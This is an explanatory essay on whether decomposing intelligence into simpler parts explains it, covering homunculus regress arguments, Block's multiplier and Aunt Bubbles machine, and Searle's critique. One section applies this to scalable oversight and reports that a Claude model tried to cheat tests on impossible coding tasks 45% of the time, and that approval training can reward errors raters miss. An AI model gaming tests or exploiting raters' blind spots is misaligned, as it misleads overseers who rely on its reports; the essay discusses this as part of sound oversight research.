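# Does splitting a task among weaker agents explain intelligence or only move it?

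## What is wrong with explaining intelligence by smaller intelligences?

Decomposition means dividing a complex ability among parts that each do a share of the work. Philosophers of mind have used it since the 1960s to explain how a brain or a computer could be intelligent. On this view, a mind may be a team of simpler agents, one of which picks out shapes while another searches memory. AI safety researchers want to break a question that no trusted person can answer into questions that trusted people, or weak and well-understood AI models, can answer. An old objection to both projects is that if the parts are intelligent too, decomposition may only move intelligence to the parts without explaining it or producing any more of it.

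Philosophers call a part of a system a homunculus (Latin for "little man") when a theorist describes it as if it were an intelligent agent. The classic example comes from theories of vision, where the objection is still easiest to understand.

### The viewer inside the head

The lens of the eye throws an image onto the retina. In *Optics* (1637), Descartes described how to check this with a dead animal's eye, by replacing the membrane at the back with a white surface and looking at the picture on it. He thought that the picture then travels on into the brain. In Descartes's view, movements in the brain act directly on the soul, and nature has arranged for the soul to then have a sensation of light or colour. He warned against explaining sight by saying that a person looks at the picture once it arrives, as if there were "yet other eyes within our brain".

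If we remove the soul from Descartes's picture of the mind and keep the rest, the picture still needs an audience. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the result the Cartesian theatre. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Homunculus problem* compares it to a control room, where the mind watches incoming perceptions as an air traffic controller watches a radar screen, and then sends orders to the muscles. *Through the Eyes of Descartes*, which sets out Dennett's argument, attributes this inner spectator to Descartes himself. That is only partly fair, because Descartes ruled out inner eyes. But he did keep something at the end of the process that does the seeing, and he explained how it sees only by appealing to what nature has ordained.

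The trouble with the spectator is simple to state. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1997), in *Re: The Homunculus Problem*, a course email, pointed out that our capacity to see and recognise images is the very thing we have to explain, so that carrying the images into the head merely duplicates the problem there. Spelled out, the argument is a regress, a chain of explanations in which each step needs another of the same kind:

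1. Whenever anything sees, it sees because an image forms inside it and an inner viewer sees that image.
2. The inner viewer sees in the same sense in which the whole person sees.
3. Nothing is its own inner viewer.
4. Anna sees a cup. By step 1, a viewer inside Anna sees an image of the cup.
5. By step 2 that viewer really does see, so step 1 applies to it as well, and a second viewer inside the first must see a further image. By step 3 the second viewer is a new one.
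6. The same reasoning applies to the second viewer and to every later one, and at each stage somebody's seeing still lacks an explanation.

Steps 1 to 3 are the premises. Rejecting any one of them stops the series, but some are better to reject than others. Without step 3, the first viewer could be its own viewer, but then the explanation is circular, because the viewer's seeing is explained by that same seeing. Principia Cybernetica Web compares this to a cake recipe that lists cake among the ingredients. A theorist could instead make an exception to step 1 and say that Anna needs an inner viewer but the viewer does not. Descartes's soul is roughly such an exception. The viewer's own seeing is then left unexplained, and if something can see without an inner viewer, it is hard to say why Anna needed one.

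That leaves step 2. Suppose that whatever takes up the image does something less than see it. One part might only register where brightness changes, and another might only compare two such signals. The explanation then makes progress, because it explains seeing in terms of parts that cannot see. Homuncular functionalism takes this approach, treating a mind as a team of ever simpler agents. In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) recalled from his own earlier work that the simplest agents are so limited that a machine could replace them.

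An infinite regress is not a fault in itself. The axioms of arithmetic generate infinitely many numbers by giving every natural number a successor, and few people object. Whether a regress damages a theory can depend on what the theorist wanted to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* shows this with a puzzle about the word "is" in sentences such as "the apple is red". Suppose someone explains that the apple stands in a certain relation to redness. That explanation also describes the apple and redness as being a certain way, so it needs the same kind of explanation, and so on without end. It is useless at every stage to a reader who did not understand such statements to begin with. But it can satisfy a reader who understood them and only wanted to know what in the world makes the sentence true, because one fact about the apple and redness makes every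 statement in the series true. The theorist of vision is in the first reader's position, because he set out not knowing what seeing consists in and every line of his account contains the word "sees".

In *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle (1949) found a similar regress in theories of action. He argued against the view that acting intelligently means first considering the right rule and then following it, so that a chef must recite a recipe to himself before he can cook from it. Ryle objected that people also consider rules well or badly. On this view, a man about to rescue a swimmer must recall a maxim about courage rather than a recipe, and picking the relevant one takes sense. If that sense depended on an earlier act of intelligent planning, and that act on another, it would be "a logical impossibility for anyone ever to break into the circle".

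Ryle concluded that intelligence lies in how someone does a thing and requires no separate act beforehand. Defenders of the view he attacked deny his premise that people must contemplate knowledge before using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reports Ginet's example of a person leaving a room, who turns the knob and pushes. He uses his knowledge that this opens the door without putting that proposition to himself. If people can use knowledge this way, the regress never starts. The two sides still disagree about what know-how is, but on either view some intelligent performances have to begin without an earlier intelligent performance to guide them.

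### Work that the judges cannot check

AI developers train their models partly on human approval. People rate the answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe tasks where raters can't do this, because the tasks have no clear standard of success and human judgement about them is prone to systematic error. One example is deciding how much an experiment on one model shows about whether a more advanced model is covertly pursuing a hidden goal. On such tasks, training on approval rewards whatever looks right to the raters, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones raters miss.

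Reviewers still catch many errors by current models fairly easily. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. A reviewer who knows that a task is impossible has an obvious reason to distrust a report of success. The worry is about work where no reviewer has such an advantage.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let weaker judges supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) traces the recognition of scalable oversight as a major safety problem to work by Amodei and colleagues in 2016. One proposal is to break the checking into pieces that the judges can handle.

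Suppose a model writes a long program and reports that the program never sends customer data outside the company. No reviewer can hold the whole program in mind. But one reviewer could check whether a single function transmits anything, another could find out which other functions pass data to it, and so on, until someone combines the answers into a verdict on the whole program. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* says that iterated amplification, a training scheme built around this kind of division, relies on people being able to split a complex task safely into smaller problems that weak AIs can solve independently.

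A reader of Ryle will notice that every reviewer in the example can already read code. Somebody also chose the questions and knew how the answers fit together. The division of labour therefore doesn't explain how anyone understands a program. Bowkis and colleagues accept a version of this point. They write that some of the pieces will themselves call for judgement, and that human experts will disagree on some of them. They think splitting a task is still useful as long as people find each piece easier to judge correctly than the whole. They consider it an open question how far that holds for AI safety research.

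### Explaining intelligence and getting more of it

Whether that concession matters depends on what the decomposition is for. A theorist of mind wants to explain intelligence without assuming any of it. Anyone who says that one part of the brain sends a "message" to another has assumed a reader who understands it. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, called this assumption a "loan of intelligence". He recommended it as the most promising way to start, but the theorist must eventually explain what the reader does without assuming that it is intelligent. Otherwise the theory still contains a little man, and it has put off the question of what makes anything intelligent.

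Dennett also noticed that some sciences can assume intelligence without ever having to explain it. Economists and game theorists assume that agents choose rationally and predict what such agents will do. They need not explain how people come to be rational, although psychologists must. Block (2007) supports the same conclusion with an everyday example in *What Is Functionalism?* One can explain how a factory produces refrigerators by describing what its assembly lines, workers and machines can do and how the factory organises them. This explanation works even if the workers are as intelligent as anybody, because it only has to explain how the refrigerators are made.

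People who design oversight schemes are closer to the factory manager than to the psychologist. They start with workers they already trust and want the group to be more competent than any one worker, so they don't need to explain the workers' intelligence. But they have two requirements that a theorist of mind does not. Each worker's piece must be easier than the original problem, since otherwise they could have given the worker the original problem. Their reasons for trusting the workers must also carry over to the combined answer. A chess computer whose circuits only add and compare numbers would satisfy the theorist, who wanted chess skill explained by parts that have none. Yet confidence that every circuit adds correctly gives nobody a reason to think that the computer's next move is a good one.

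### A recipe and its cooks

To illustrate the terms for what a decomposition achieves, suppose a bakery sells an elaborate layer cake from a recipe that a pastry chef wrote years ago. All of the present cooks can follow the recipe, though none of them could have written it.

To *discharge* an ability is to explain it by parts that lack it, so that nothing intelligent remains unexplained. Suppose every line of a cake recipe is as simple as "beat for four minutes" or "bake at 170 degrees for 35 minutes", so that a motor, a thermostat and a timer could carry it out. None of them can make a cake alone, but together, in the right order, they can. Harnad, who takes the word "discharge" from Dennett, suggests a good test of an explanation, which is to state it explicitly enough to find out whether it would work on a computer. An explanation that relied on human cooks would not quite pass, even with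 so plain a recipe, because it would leave their ability to read the recipe unexplained. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, makes the point about assembly instructions, which work only if the reader already knows what a screwdriver is and how to use one. Applying instructions is itself a skill, so if every skill needed instructions, Ryle's regress would start again.

*Partial discharge* explains a higher ability by a lower one that itself remains unexplained. It is common in real recipes. "Fold in the flour until the batter looks smooth" requires someone who can recognise smooth batter. Most adults can do this, and it takes much less ability than making the cake, but the recipe does not explain how they do it. In Dennett's terms, the bakery still owes part of its loan.

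*Relocation* moves the ability that needs explaining somewhere else. It can go into the parts, as when one line of the recipe reads "make the filling as a good pastry chef would". It can go into the plan, as when the bakery's cake is good because the absent chef wrote a good recipe. The same cooks would follow a bad recipe just as carefully and produce a bad cake. The ability can also go into stored data, such as a binder where the chef recorded how to handle every mishap she had ever met. Or it can go to an interpreter outside the system, such as a customer who receives a box of sponge, cream and fruit and knows how to turn them into a cake.

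The same bakery can be an example of more than one of these, depending on which ability is being explained. If machines replace the cooks, the bakery discharges the ability to carry out the recipe but relocates the ability to devise one. A full explanation of baking therefore also has to account for the chef's ability to devise the recipe.

The manager, by contrast, can accept partial discharge indefinitely if all she wants is a steady supply of cakes, since she has good reason to trust her cooks to recognise smooth batter. Relocation into the plan is more serious for her when she does not know who wrote the plan. Cooks who could not have written a recipe may also be unable to tell that it is bad, so they could follow it exactly and still make the customers ill.

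## When do simpler parts explain an intelligent whole?

Unlike a bakery manager, a theorist of mind cannot stop dividing a task while the parts still have unexplained intelligence, and so needs a way to tell when an explanation is finished. Psychologists and philosophers developed one over roughly thirty years, starting with the psychologist Fred Attneave's *In Defense of Homunculi* (1961).

Attneave argued that an inner agent leads to a regress only "if we try to make the homunculus do everything", in reply to people who thought that any inner agent would. *Reductionism ad absurdum* (Nizami, 2017) quotes this passage in order to attack it. Suppose a psychologist explains how the brain finds edges and groups them into shapes, but leaves an inner agent to recognise the shapes. That agent does less than the whole person. Somebody else can then explain part of the agent's job, which leaves a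 smaller agent inside the first. Attneave imagined a nest of homunculi, each with an outer layer of functions that the next smaller one lacks.

Nizami thinks that Attneave's nest of homunculi collapses. If the innermost homunculus controls one function and the next controls two, then the second adds only one of its own. The same holds all the way up, so every homunculus has the same amount of responsibility. This doesn't seem to undermine the proposal, because ten homunculi with one job each still make a finite series, and the ten jobs can all be different. The real gap is that Attneave explains what to take away from the homunculus but says little about what may remain. A nest can shrink at every step and still have something in the middle that sees. His candidate was a neuron that "decides", from the activity of receptors and other neurons, whether to start a given behaviour. That would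 be simple enough if deciding means only firing above some threshold, but somebody would have to show that it does.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor shifted attention from the agent to its instructions in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (1968), which describes a little man who lives in the head and keeps a library. When someone wants to tie his shoes, the little man takes down a volume called *Tying One's Shoes* and reads an instruction to take the left end of the lace in the left hand. He pushes a button labelled with that instruction, and a system of wheels, levers and hydraulics moves the hand. He continues until he reads the word "end", then puts the book back.

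Fodor defended the story, though Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, takes it as a joke at the expense of inner agents. Fodor said that the instructions did the explaining and that the little man was a "representative pro tem", a temporary stand-in for whatever faculties apply them. He knew of no correct theory of those faculties, and he thought that assigning their work to a little man at least made this ignorance explicit. More little men could fill part of the gap, such as a foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces, with workers under him who only search for traces of shoelace or bend the fingers of the left hand. In the terms used for the bakery, this is partial discharge, because the book explains the order of the movements but nothing yet explains how anyone reads it.

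Dennett's essays of the 1970s, many of them collected in *Brainstorms* (1978), added a stopping point. Figdor quotes his requirement that the most basic parts must not perform tasks or follow procedures that take intelligence. Dennett later called this picture a pyramid of homunculi, but by then he had doubts about how such a team gets its work done. William Lycan's *Consciousness* (1987) turned the method of explanation into a theory of what minds are. In a later passage that Figdor also quotes, Lycan describes a team whose members are "individually more specialized and less talented" than the person. He needs both conditions because dividing the labour doesn't by itself make the labourers simpler, just as a heart surgeon is more specialised than a family doctor but no less able.

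### Four conditions

Figdor finds three conditions in this literature: the parts' abilities must differ from the ability of the whole, they must be simpler, and the theorist must repeat the procedure until nothing mental remains. With Fodor's emphasis on instructions, the requirements for discharge come to four:

1. Each part is less capable than the whole.
2. Each level of parts is simpler than the level above it.
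3. A mechanism can replace the lowest parts.
4. The theorist states the organisation openly, meaning which part does what, in what order, and how the results combine.

A theory can meet the first condition but break the second. It might divide seeing into finding edges and recognising objects, each of which is less than seeing, but then explain recognition by a part that looks at the edges and works out what they belong to. That part would need the full ability to see. The third condition is separate because a series of agents can get simpler for ever without reaching anything mindless, for example if each is half as clever as the one before. The fourth rules out explanations that list simple parts without saying how they combine into a mind, just as someone with a box of unconnected radio components still has to be told how to wire them.

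In *Functional analysis* (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins gives a good account of where mechanism begins. He distinguishes two ways of explaining what a thing is able or apt to do. The first, which he calls subsumption under a law, applies a general law to the thing. A submerged cork rises because it weighs less than the water it displaces, and this follows from Archimedes' principle, which holds for all submerged objects. The second, analysis, explains one ability by several others and their organisation, as Block did with the refrigerator factory. Those other abilities may need analysis in turn. Analysis ends when general laws explain what the remaining parts do, as they explain the cork.

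Explaining a real brain takes a second step after analysis. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, Cummins holds that the theorist must then show that some physical structure has the abilities in question. If a program recognises faces, its steps are enough for the task, but people may use different ones. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block describes two machines that multiply decimal numbers and can't be told apart by their answers alone. One works in decimal throughout, while the other converts the numbers to binary and converts the result back.

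Figdor thinks the first two conditions are unnecessary, because scientists often explain what a whole does by citing parts that do the same thing. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate, and planets rotate in part because the nuclei of their atoms do. Psychologists apply the same mathematical model of learning to animals and to groups of neurons, and they describe both as predicting. Figdor sees no reason to rule out this kind of explanation only for minds.

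Figdor's own discussion suggests an answer. She cites the philosopher Elliott Sober's point that rotating nuclei can help explain why a particular planet rotates, but not what rotation is. This isn't a problem for physicists, because they have equations that settle what counts as rotating. Figdor argues that psychologists are getting similar equations, such as a model of how people choose between two options, and can use them to ascribe choosing to both neurons and people. If she is right, the equations explain what choosing is, and the decomposition no longer has to. The conditions apply to a theorist who has no such account and hopes to get one by decomposing the mind, like the theorist of vision who began without knowing what seeing consists in.

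### How much an analysis explains

An analysis can meet the conditions and still explain very little. Cummins therefore proposed a rough measure of how interesting an analysis is, based on how much less sophisticated the parts' abilities are than the whole's, how different they are in kind, and how complex the organisation is.

Cummins tried the measure on a deliberately silly case. Every part of the circulatory system makes a sound, and together the sounds make up the noise of the circulation, to which the heart contributes the throb. This is true, but the parts and the whole both make noise, and the only organisation is that the noises happen together. He was excited by the computer, which can solve problems in logic even though its parts can do little more than store ones and zeros.

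The third factor in the measure depends on the other two. The wider the gap between what the parts can do and what the whole can do, the more sophisticated the organisation has to be. A recipe for professional bakers can be just "make a sponge", but one for a motor, a thermostat and a timer would have to specify every quantity, temperature and interval. A theorist may welcome the more detailed plan, since it can be inspected in a way that a baker's skill cannot. But the theorist has then explained the ability only given the plan, and a complicated plan needs its own explanation.

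Cummins also concluded that the more the organisation explains, the less the material does. A person and a machine might solve a problem in substantially the same way despite being made of quite different materials. A bell and a synthesizer can make similar sounds, but the explanations of those sounds have little in common, because a bell has hardly any organisation that a synthesizer could share.

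Cummins's measure has no units, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers have found it vague. It was meant to deal with cases such as a bit of dirt that lodges in a pipe and happens to act as a valve. Blocking the flow is not much simpler than controlling it, or very different from it, so by this measure analyzing the pipe in terms of the dirt is of no interest. Cummins accepted that such verdicts are a matter of degree, though in arithmetic, at least, it is possible to count.

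### Six times eight

Block explains multiplication with a machine that has three registers, which are places to store a number. The user puts the numbers to be multiplied in registers M and N, and the answer appears in register A. The program is short:

1. Put 0 in A.
2. Check whether N holds 0. If it does, stop.
3. Otherwise subtract 1 from N, add the number in M to A, and go back to step 2.

With 6 in M and 8 in N, A goes from 0 to 6, 12, 18 and so on, while N counts down from 8. When N reaches 0, A holds 48. Searle retells the example in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). He has six added to itself seven times because he starts from the first six rather than from zero, as Block does.

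No part of this machine can multiply. One part adds but doesn't count its additions, another subtracts 1 from a number, and a third only checks whether a number is zero. The machine can multiply because the loop makes it add once for every unit in N and then stop.

Adding is still an intellectual ability, so the analysis has to go on. In Searle's version the machine next turns the numbers into binary, where each column is worth twice the column to its right. Six is 110, or four plus two. On its second pass through the loop the machine has to add six to six:

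- In the right-hand column, 0 and 0 make 0.
- In the second column, 1 and 1 make 10, which is binary for two. The machine writes 0 and carries 1.
- In the third column, 1 and 1 and the carried 1 make 11, or three. The machine writes 1 and carries 1.
- The carried 1 goes into the fourth column, and the result is 1100, or twelve.

When the addition of two six-digit numbers is split by column, the part that handles one column cannot add the whole numbers. It receives only one digit from each number and sometimes a carry. The arrangement of the parts has to put the columns in order and pass each carry to the left.

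Block's circuit for adding two binary digits uses two gates, its smallest parts, neither of which can add on its own. Each gate takes two inputs and gives one output. An AND gate gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an exclusive-or gate gives 1 only if the inputs differ. Both gates receive the same two digits. The AND gate's output is the left digit of the answer, and the exclusive-or gate's output is the right digit.

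| Digits to add | AND gate (left digit) | Exclusive-or gate (right digit) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | zero |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | one |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | one |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | two |

Neither gate alone can add one and one. The AND gate produces only the carry, and the exclusive-or gate gives the same output for one and one as for zero and zero. The circuit adds because its wiring puts the AND gate's output in the twos column.

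Cummins's trade-off shows up in the number of parts. At the top level, a single instruction to multiply was enough. At the level of gates, a column that receives a carry needs two of Block's circuits and one further gate, five gates in all. The number 48 takes up six binary columns, and a simple adder of that width has 27 gates, not counting those that check for zero, subtract 1 and run the loop.

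Below the level of gates, the explanation shifts from arithmetic to electronics. In one type of AND gate that Block describes, two switches sit on the same circuit. When both are closed, current flows through an electromagnet, which pulls a third switch shut. The laws of electricity explain this completely, without reference to numbers. Block calls such a part a primitive processor. Cognitive scientists need to know what it does, but can leave how it works to electronics. For the same reason, the arithmetic doesn't depend on what the gate is made of. Block draws one made of a cat on a leash and three mice. The cat strains hard enough to let the third mouse reach its cheese only when the cat can see the other two mice.

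Block also points out that somebody could build an adder with a whole computer, or a person, in place of each gate. This would be wasteful, and the people would not be primitive processors, because how a person follows the rule for an AND gate would still need a psychological explanation. But a switch could replace any of the people without changing the adder's answers. The third condition is therefore about the job a part does, so a part can be intelligent as long as its job doesn't require intelligence.

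In Searle's retelling there is a homunculus at every level. The top one knows how to multiply, the one below can only add, and those at the bottom just say "Zero one, zero one". Searle rejects this account because he thinks a voltage counts as a zero or a one only for somebody who interprets it that way. If his objection can be met, the example satisfies all four conditions and explains the ability to carry out a multiplication in terms of simpler abilities. It does not explain how anyone realised that repeated addition gives the right answer, an insight that was already in the program before the machine ran.

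### The human computer

The model for such explanations is older than the debate about homunculi. It comes from Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers* (1936), written when a computer was a person who did calculations for a living. Turing considered how such a person works with pencil and squared paper. She can take in only a few symbols at a glance and tell only a limited number of symbols apart. Her next step depends on the symbols in front of her and on what Turing called her state of mind, which amounts to how far she has got and what she is about to do. Turing argued that her work divides into steps so small that each changes no more than one symbol. A finite table can then describe the whole calculation by listing, for every combination of state and symbol, what to write, where to look next and which state to enter.

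A machine can follow the table as well as she can. Searle lists the elementary operations of a Turing machine as rewriting a 0 as a 1, rewriting a 1 as a 0, and shifting the tape one square to the left or right. Each instruction gives a condition and the action to take if it holds. To add one to a binary number, for example, the machine starts at the right-hand end and needs just two instructions:

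- If the digit is 1, rewrite it as 0 and move to the next digit on the left.
- If the digit is 0, rewrite it as 1 and stop.

Given 0111, which is seven, the machine changes the three 1s to 0s and the 0 to a 1. The result is 1000, or eight. A clerk could do the same without knowing that the marks stood for numbers.

Turing replaced the clerk's "state of mind", which might look like a leftover homunculus, with a written note. He supposed that before taking a break, the clerk writes down how to carry on, so that whoever comes back to the desk can resume from the note. If a note can always replace the state of mind, the explanation doesn't need the state of mind. This also gives Ryle's regress a place to end, because a rule such as "if the digit is 1, rewrite it as 0" is so simple that a machine can apply it without any prior thought.

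Turing's analysis is a good model because he began with a worker who was undoubtedly intelligent and determined how little of her intelligence the task required. Like the multiplication example, it applies only to work for which somebody already has a rule, and the table doesn't explain how a mathematician finds one.

### Aunt Bubbles

In 1950 Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person. The machine counts as intelligent if the judge cannot tell which is which. Block responded by imagining a machine that would pass the test but that he considered completely stupid.

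Block supposes that the test lasts an hour. Typing speed and the number of keys are limited, so the number of possible opening messages is finite. A team of programmers lists them all and writes one sensible reply to each. To make this easier, they imagine how Block's Aunt Bubbles would reply if her nephew had brought her to the test. If the judge types "Explain general relativity", she might tell him to ask her nephew, who is the professor. Under each reply, the programmers list everything the judge could type next, including nonsense, and write one response to each. They continue until the hour is used up. This produces a tree in which every path from top to bottom is a conversation where Aunt Bubbles makes sense.

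During the test, the machine finds the judge's message in the tree, prints the reply below it, and waits for the next message. Aunt Bubbles herself could not do better, but Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a jukebox" because the programmers thought of every clever remark beforehand.

The machine appears to meet all four conditions. One part compares strings of characters and another prints them. Neither can hold a conversation, and logic gates could do both jobs. The procedure fits into one sentence. But the programmers' ability to give sensible replies has only moved into stored data, and nothing has explained how anyone has that ability.

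By Cummins's measure, the organisation ought to be very complex, because the gap between matching characters and making conversation is enormous. But "find the message and print the reply" is about as simple as a procedure can be, so the complexity has to be in the tree. If the tree counts as part of the organisation, then stating the organisation openly means writing out every reply in the tree, and each reply is a piece of intelligent behaviour that still lacks an explanation. So the fourth condition has to cover stored data as well as procedure. It must also require that the theorist be able to explain where the plan and the data came from without relying on the ability he set out to explain.

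The person who wrote the multiplication program did not have to know what six times eight is. The same three lines work for any two whole numbers that fit in the registers, and with larger registers they work for larger numbers. A machine that looks up products in a table needs a million entries to cover every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. Somebody has to work out those entries in advance, and the machine still cannot multiply 1,000 by 2. Block notes a similar difference between his machine, which cannot reply once its stored conversations run out, and a real person, who on the usual view in cognitive science could go on indefinitely with unlimited memory and motivation.

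A good explanation can rely on stored data. Block's example of a good analysis is a word-recogniser with three parts. The first fetches a word, the second compares it with the entries in a dictionary until it finds a match, and the third retrieves the grammar and meaning from the matching entry. This is a fair explanation of how a system could recognise words, but a poor one of how anyone came to know what they mean, because the dictionary already contains their meanings. Much ordinary human competence also relies on stored answers. For example, a child who has memorised that six eights are forty-eight recalls the answer instead of working it out by adding, as an adult might.

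Block holds that a machine could process information quite differently from a person and still be intelligent. This is his reply to some readers' suspicion that he is prejudiced against machines that don't work as people do. He objects to this machine because the way it processes information is unintelligent. A customer who only wants good conversation may not care, just as a shopkeeper doesn't care whether a calculator adds or looks up the answer in a table. But the difference matters to someone who wants to know how the machine can hold a conversation.

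Block also concedes that nobody could build the machine. With 50 keys and five keystrokes a second, a typist can produce 18,000 characters in an hour, and the number of different strings of that length has more than 30,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. This doesn't affect his argument, because a definition of intelligence, or a set of conditions for explaining it, has to be correct for imaginary cases too. But it does limit how far anyone can use the example against real systems. A machine of ordinary size that could talk sensibly for an hour about any topic the judge chose would have to produce many of its replies from something much more compact than a list. What it had stored would determine how much of its competence came from that process and how much from people who had done the thinking earlier.

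## What do critics say such explanations leave out?

Searle retold the story of the multiplying machine to attack it. He thinks one homunculus remains even at the bottom, namely whoever treats the circuit's voltages as zeros and ones.

### Who reads the zeros and ones?

Block's electrical gates run on 4 volts and 7 volts, and only convention determines which of the two counts as a 1. That convention also determines which logical operation a gate performs, because nothing inside the gate favours one description over another. Suppose a gate puts out 7 volts only when both of its inputs are at 7 volts. If 7 volts counts as a 1, this is an AND gate. If 4 volts counts as a 1, the same gate gives a 1 whenever at least one input is a 1, which makes it an OR gate.

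Searle contrasts computers with carburettors. A carburettor can be brass or steel, but it couldn't be made of pigeons, because it has to produce a certain physical effect. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed that trained pigeons could carry out a computation, since all that matters is that someone can assign digits to what they do. Searle replies that this definition makes anything a computer. By that standard, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the structure of the program, and a big enough wall would be running every program.

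Searle regards the wall as a symptom of a deeper problem. An object in nature might be shaped like a chair, but it functions as a chair only for someone who uses it as one. He thinks the same is true of symbols. (His better-known Chinese room argument takes the symbols for granted and denies that handling them amounts to understanding.) This isn't a problem for an ordinary computer, because "each user is the homunculus in question", but a brain has no user. He compares asking how the visual system computes an object's distance to asking how a nail computes how far to travel into a board.

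One reply is to define computation by what causes what. Searle himself mentions unpublished work by Brian Smith, Vinod Goel and John Batali that points in this direction. On this account, a system runs a program only if its states would change as the program requires for any input, including inputs it never receives. If one of the gate's two 7-volt inputs drops to 4 volts, for example, its output drops too. With enough ingenuity, somebody could match one minute of molecular motion in the wall to one minute of WordStar. But if the typist had pressed a different key, WordStar would have shown a different letter, and there is no reason to think the wall would have changed to match.

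Searle grants that a tighter definition of computation would probably rule out the claim that a wall runs a program. He thinks the deeper problem would remain, because a physical state would still count as computational only under somebody's interpretation. A tighter definition seems to help more than he allows. Swapping which voltage counts as 1 and which as 0 turns "AND" into "OR", but it doesn't change how the output voltage depends on the inputs, which an engineer can measure. If the computation is that pattern of dependence, it exists whether or not anyone interprets it.

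Searle accepts that brains may contain such patterns and that we could use them to predict later stages from earlier ones. He denies that the patterns explain anything, because he thinks only the physical medium has causal powers. But people explain a room's steady temperature by saying that the thermostat turns the heating off when the room gets warm, and the explanation is the same whether the thermostat contains a metal strip or an electronic sensor. If we define a computer by its causal pattern, we can explain its behavior in the same way, whatever it is made of.

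The causal pattern doesn't determine what the states stand for. The lights on an adder might stand for a number of cups, or for nothing. A calculator's user decides what its display stands for, which, in the terms used for the bakery, relocates that job to an outside interpreter. This relocates very little, because the user has to read "48" as a number but doesn't have to know what six times eight is, and she usually uses the calculator because she doesn't. A brain has no user, but it has a body. If some activity in Anna's brain makes her hand open to the width of a cup, it does so whether or not anyone reads the activity as a width. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough for the activity to mean anything. So the reply works for the bottom level of the multiplication example, but Searle is right that breaking a task into switches does not explain meaning.

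Dennett (2001), in *The Computational Perspective*, suggested ignoring the question of how to define computation, just as one need not argue about whether viruses are alive. In his view, some processes are obviously computational and others obviously aren't. That advice is sensible for someone building models of the mind, but it doesn't answer Searle, who wanted to know what makes even the obvious cases computational.

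### Words for whole people

Some critics think that saying a neuron "decides" is the same kind of mistake as saying that Anna's hand agreed to pay the rent because it moved the pen when she signed her lease.

In *The Homunculus Fallacy* (1971), the philosopher Anthony Kenny objected to psychologists, physiologists and computer experts who describe brains or electrical systems with words that apply to whole human beings. He thought this was dangerous even as a teaching aid. Nizami reports that one of Kenny's targets was the psychologist Richard Gregory, who had warned against putting a second pair of eyes inside the head and then asked how information from the eyes gets into "the language of the brain". Kenny protested that brains don't speak a language.

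The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker made a stronger version of the charge in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). They called the mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the theory of parts and wholes. As Figdor explains their view, applying psychological words to parts of a person is nonsense because of what those words mean. If so, no experiment could show that a neuron decides, any more than one could show that Anna's hand had agreed to the lease.

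Dennett replied that scientists use words like "decide" in a weaker sense when they apply them to parts. In a phrase Figdor quotes, he says the parts have "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" versions of a person's abilities. Someone who decides to take an umbrella knows what rain does, can give a reason, and may change her mind at the door. A neuron that "decides" to fire does none of this. It combines its inputs and either fires or doesn't. Dennett thinks this is enough like deciding to make the word useful, without implying that the neuron is a person.

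The reply works if the theorist can say what the weaker sense is. For example, the theorist can replace "the neuron decides" with "the neuron fires when its combined input passes a threshold", and Kenny could hardly object to that. Aftab (2022), in *Beyond Grammar*, defends talk of "prediction" in perception in much the same way. He agrees that arguments about the word are worth having because they help to avoid muddle, but he argues that the brain processes scientists have proposed need discussion whatever we call them.

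Describing the weaker agents with prefixes such as "semi-" doesn't work if the theorist offers nothing else. "Semi-decides" implies that part of deciding is missing but doesn't specify which part, and the part that remains could be the one that needed explaining. Kenny's warning is therefore good advice for writing and reading such theories, even if he and Hacker have not shown that every such theory is confused.

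Others, including Amélie Rorty in her 1971 reply to Kenny, have defended the homunculus as a metaphor. Nizami is unconvinced, and counts at least 22 uses of "homunculus" or "homunculi" in the last six pages of the first chapter of *Spikes*, a much-cited book about neural signals. The count doesn't settle much, because writers can repeat a metaphor as often as they like. It matters more whether the book's authors could have written those pages without it.

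### Does the regress really end?

Nizami thinks that Attneave and Dennett simply assumed that the series of homunculi ends. He argues that a homunculus, by definition, can do everything its host can do, so it must contain another that is just as capable, and so on forever. Giving the inner ones less to do, he says, changes the definition without removing the homunculus. He adds that even Dennett's most stupid homunculi make a decision when they say yes or no, and making decisions is something whole people do.

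Nizami finds support in a 1980 critique of Dennett by the philosopher Joseph Margolis. Margolis accepted that a theorist can make the parts as numerous and as simple as they like. But he thought each part would still have a purpose or handle information, and that nobody knew how to get from these to parts that do neither. Nizami also quotes McMullen, who thinks a "completely stupid knower" is a contradiction in terms.

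The argument from definition is weak. The regress about vision depends on the premise that the inner viewer sees in the same sense as the whole person, and Nizami's definition makes that premise part of the word's meaning. Attneave and Dennett reject the premise, and they can avoid the definition by calling the parts something else. Conscious Entities, a blog on the philosophy of mind, suggests roughly this. It accepts Dennett's method but would call the parts "black boxes", meaning stages of a process that nobody can explain yet.

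Nizami also objects that homunculi, unlike neurons, sit inside one another. He considers comparing homunculi to an army, in which platoons belong to companies although no soldier stands inside another, but rejects the comparison because the traditional homunculi are literally nested. But decomposition only requires parts that belong to larger parts, as neurons belong to circuits.

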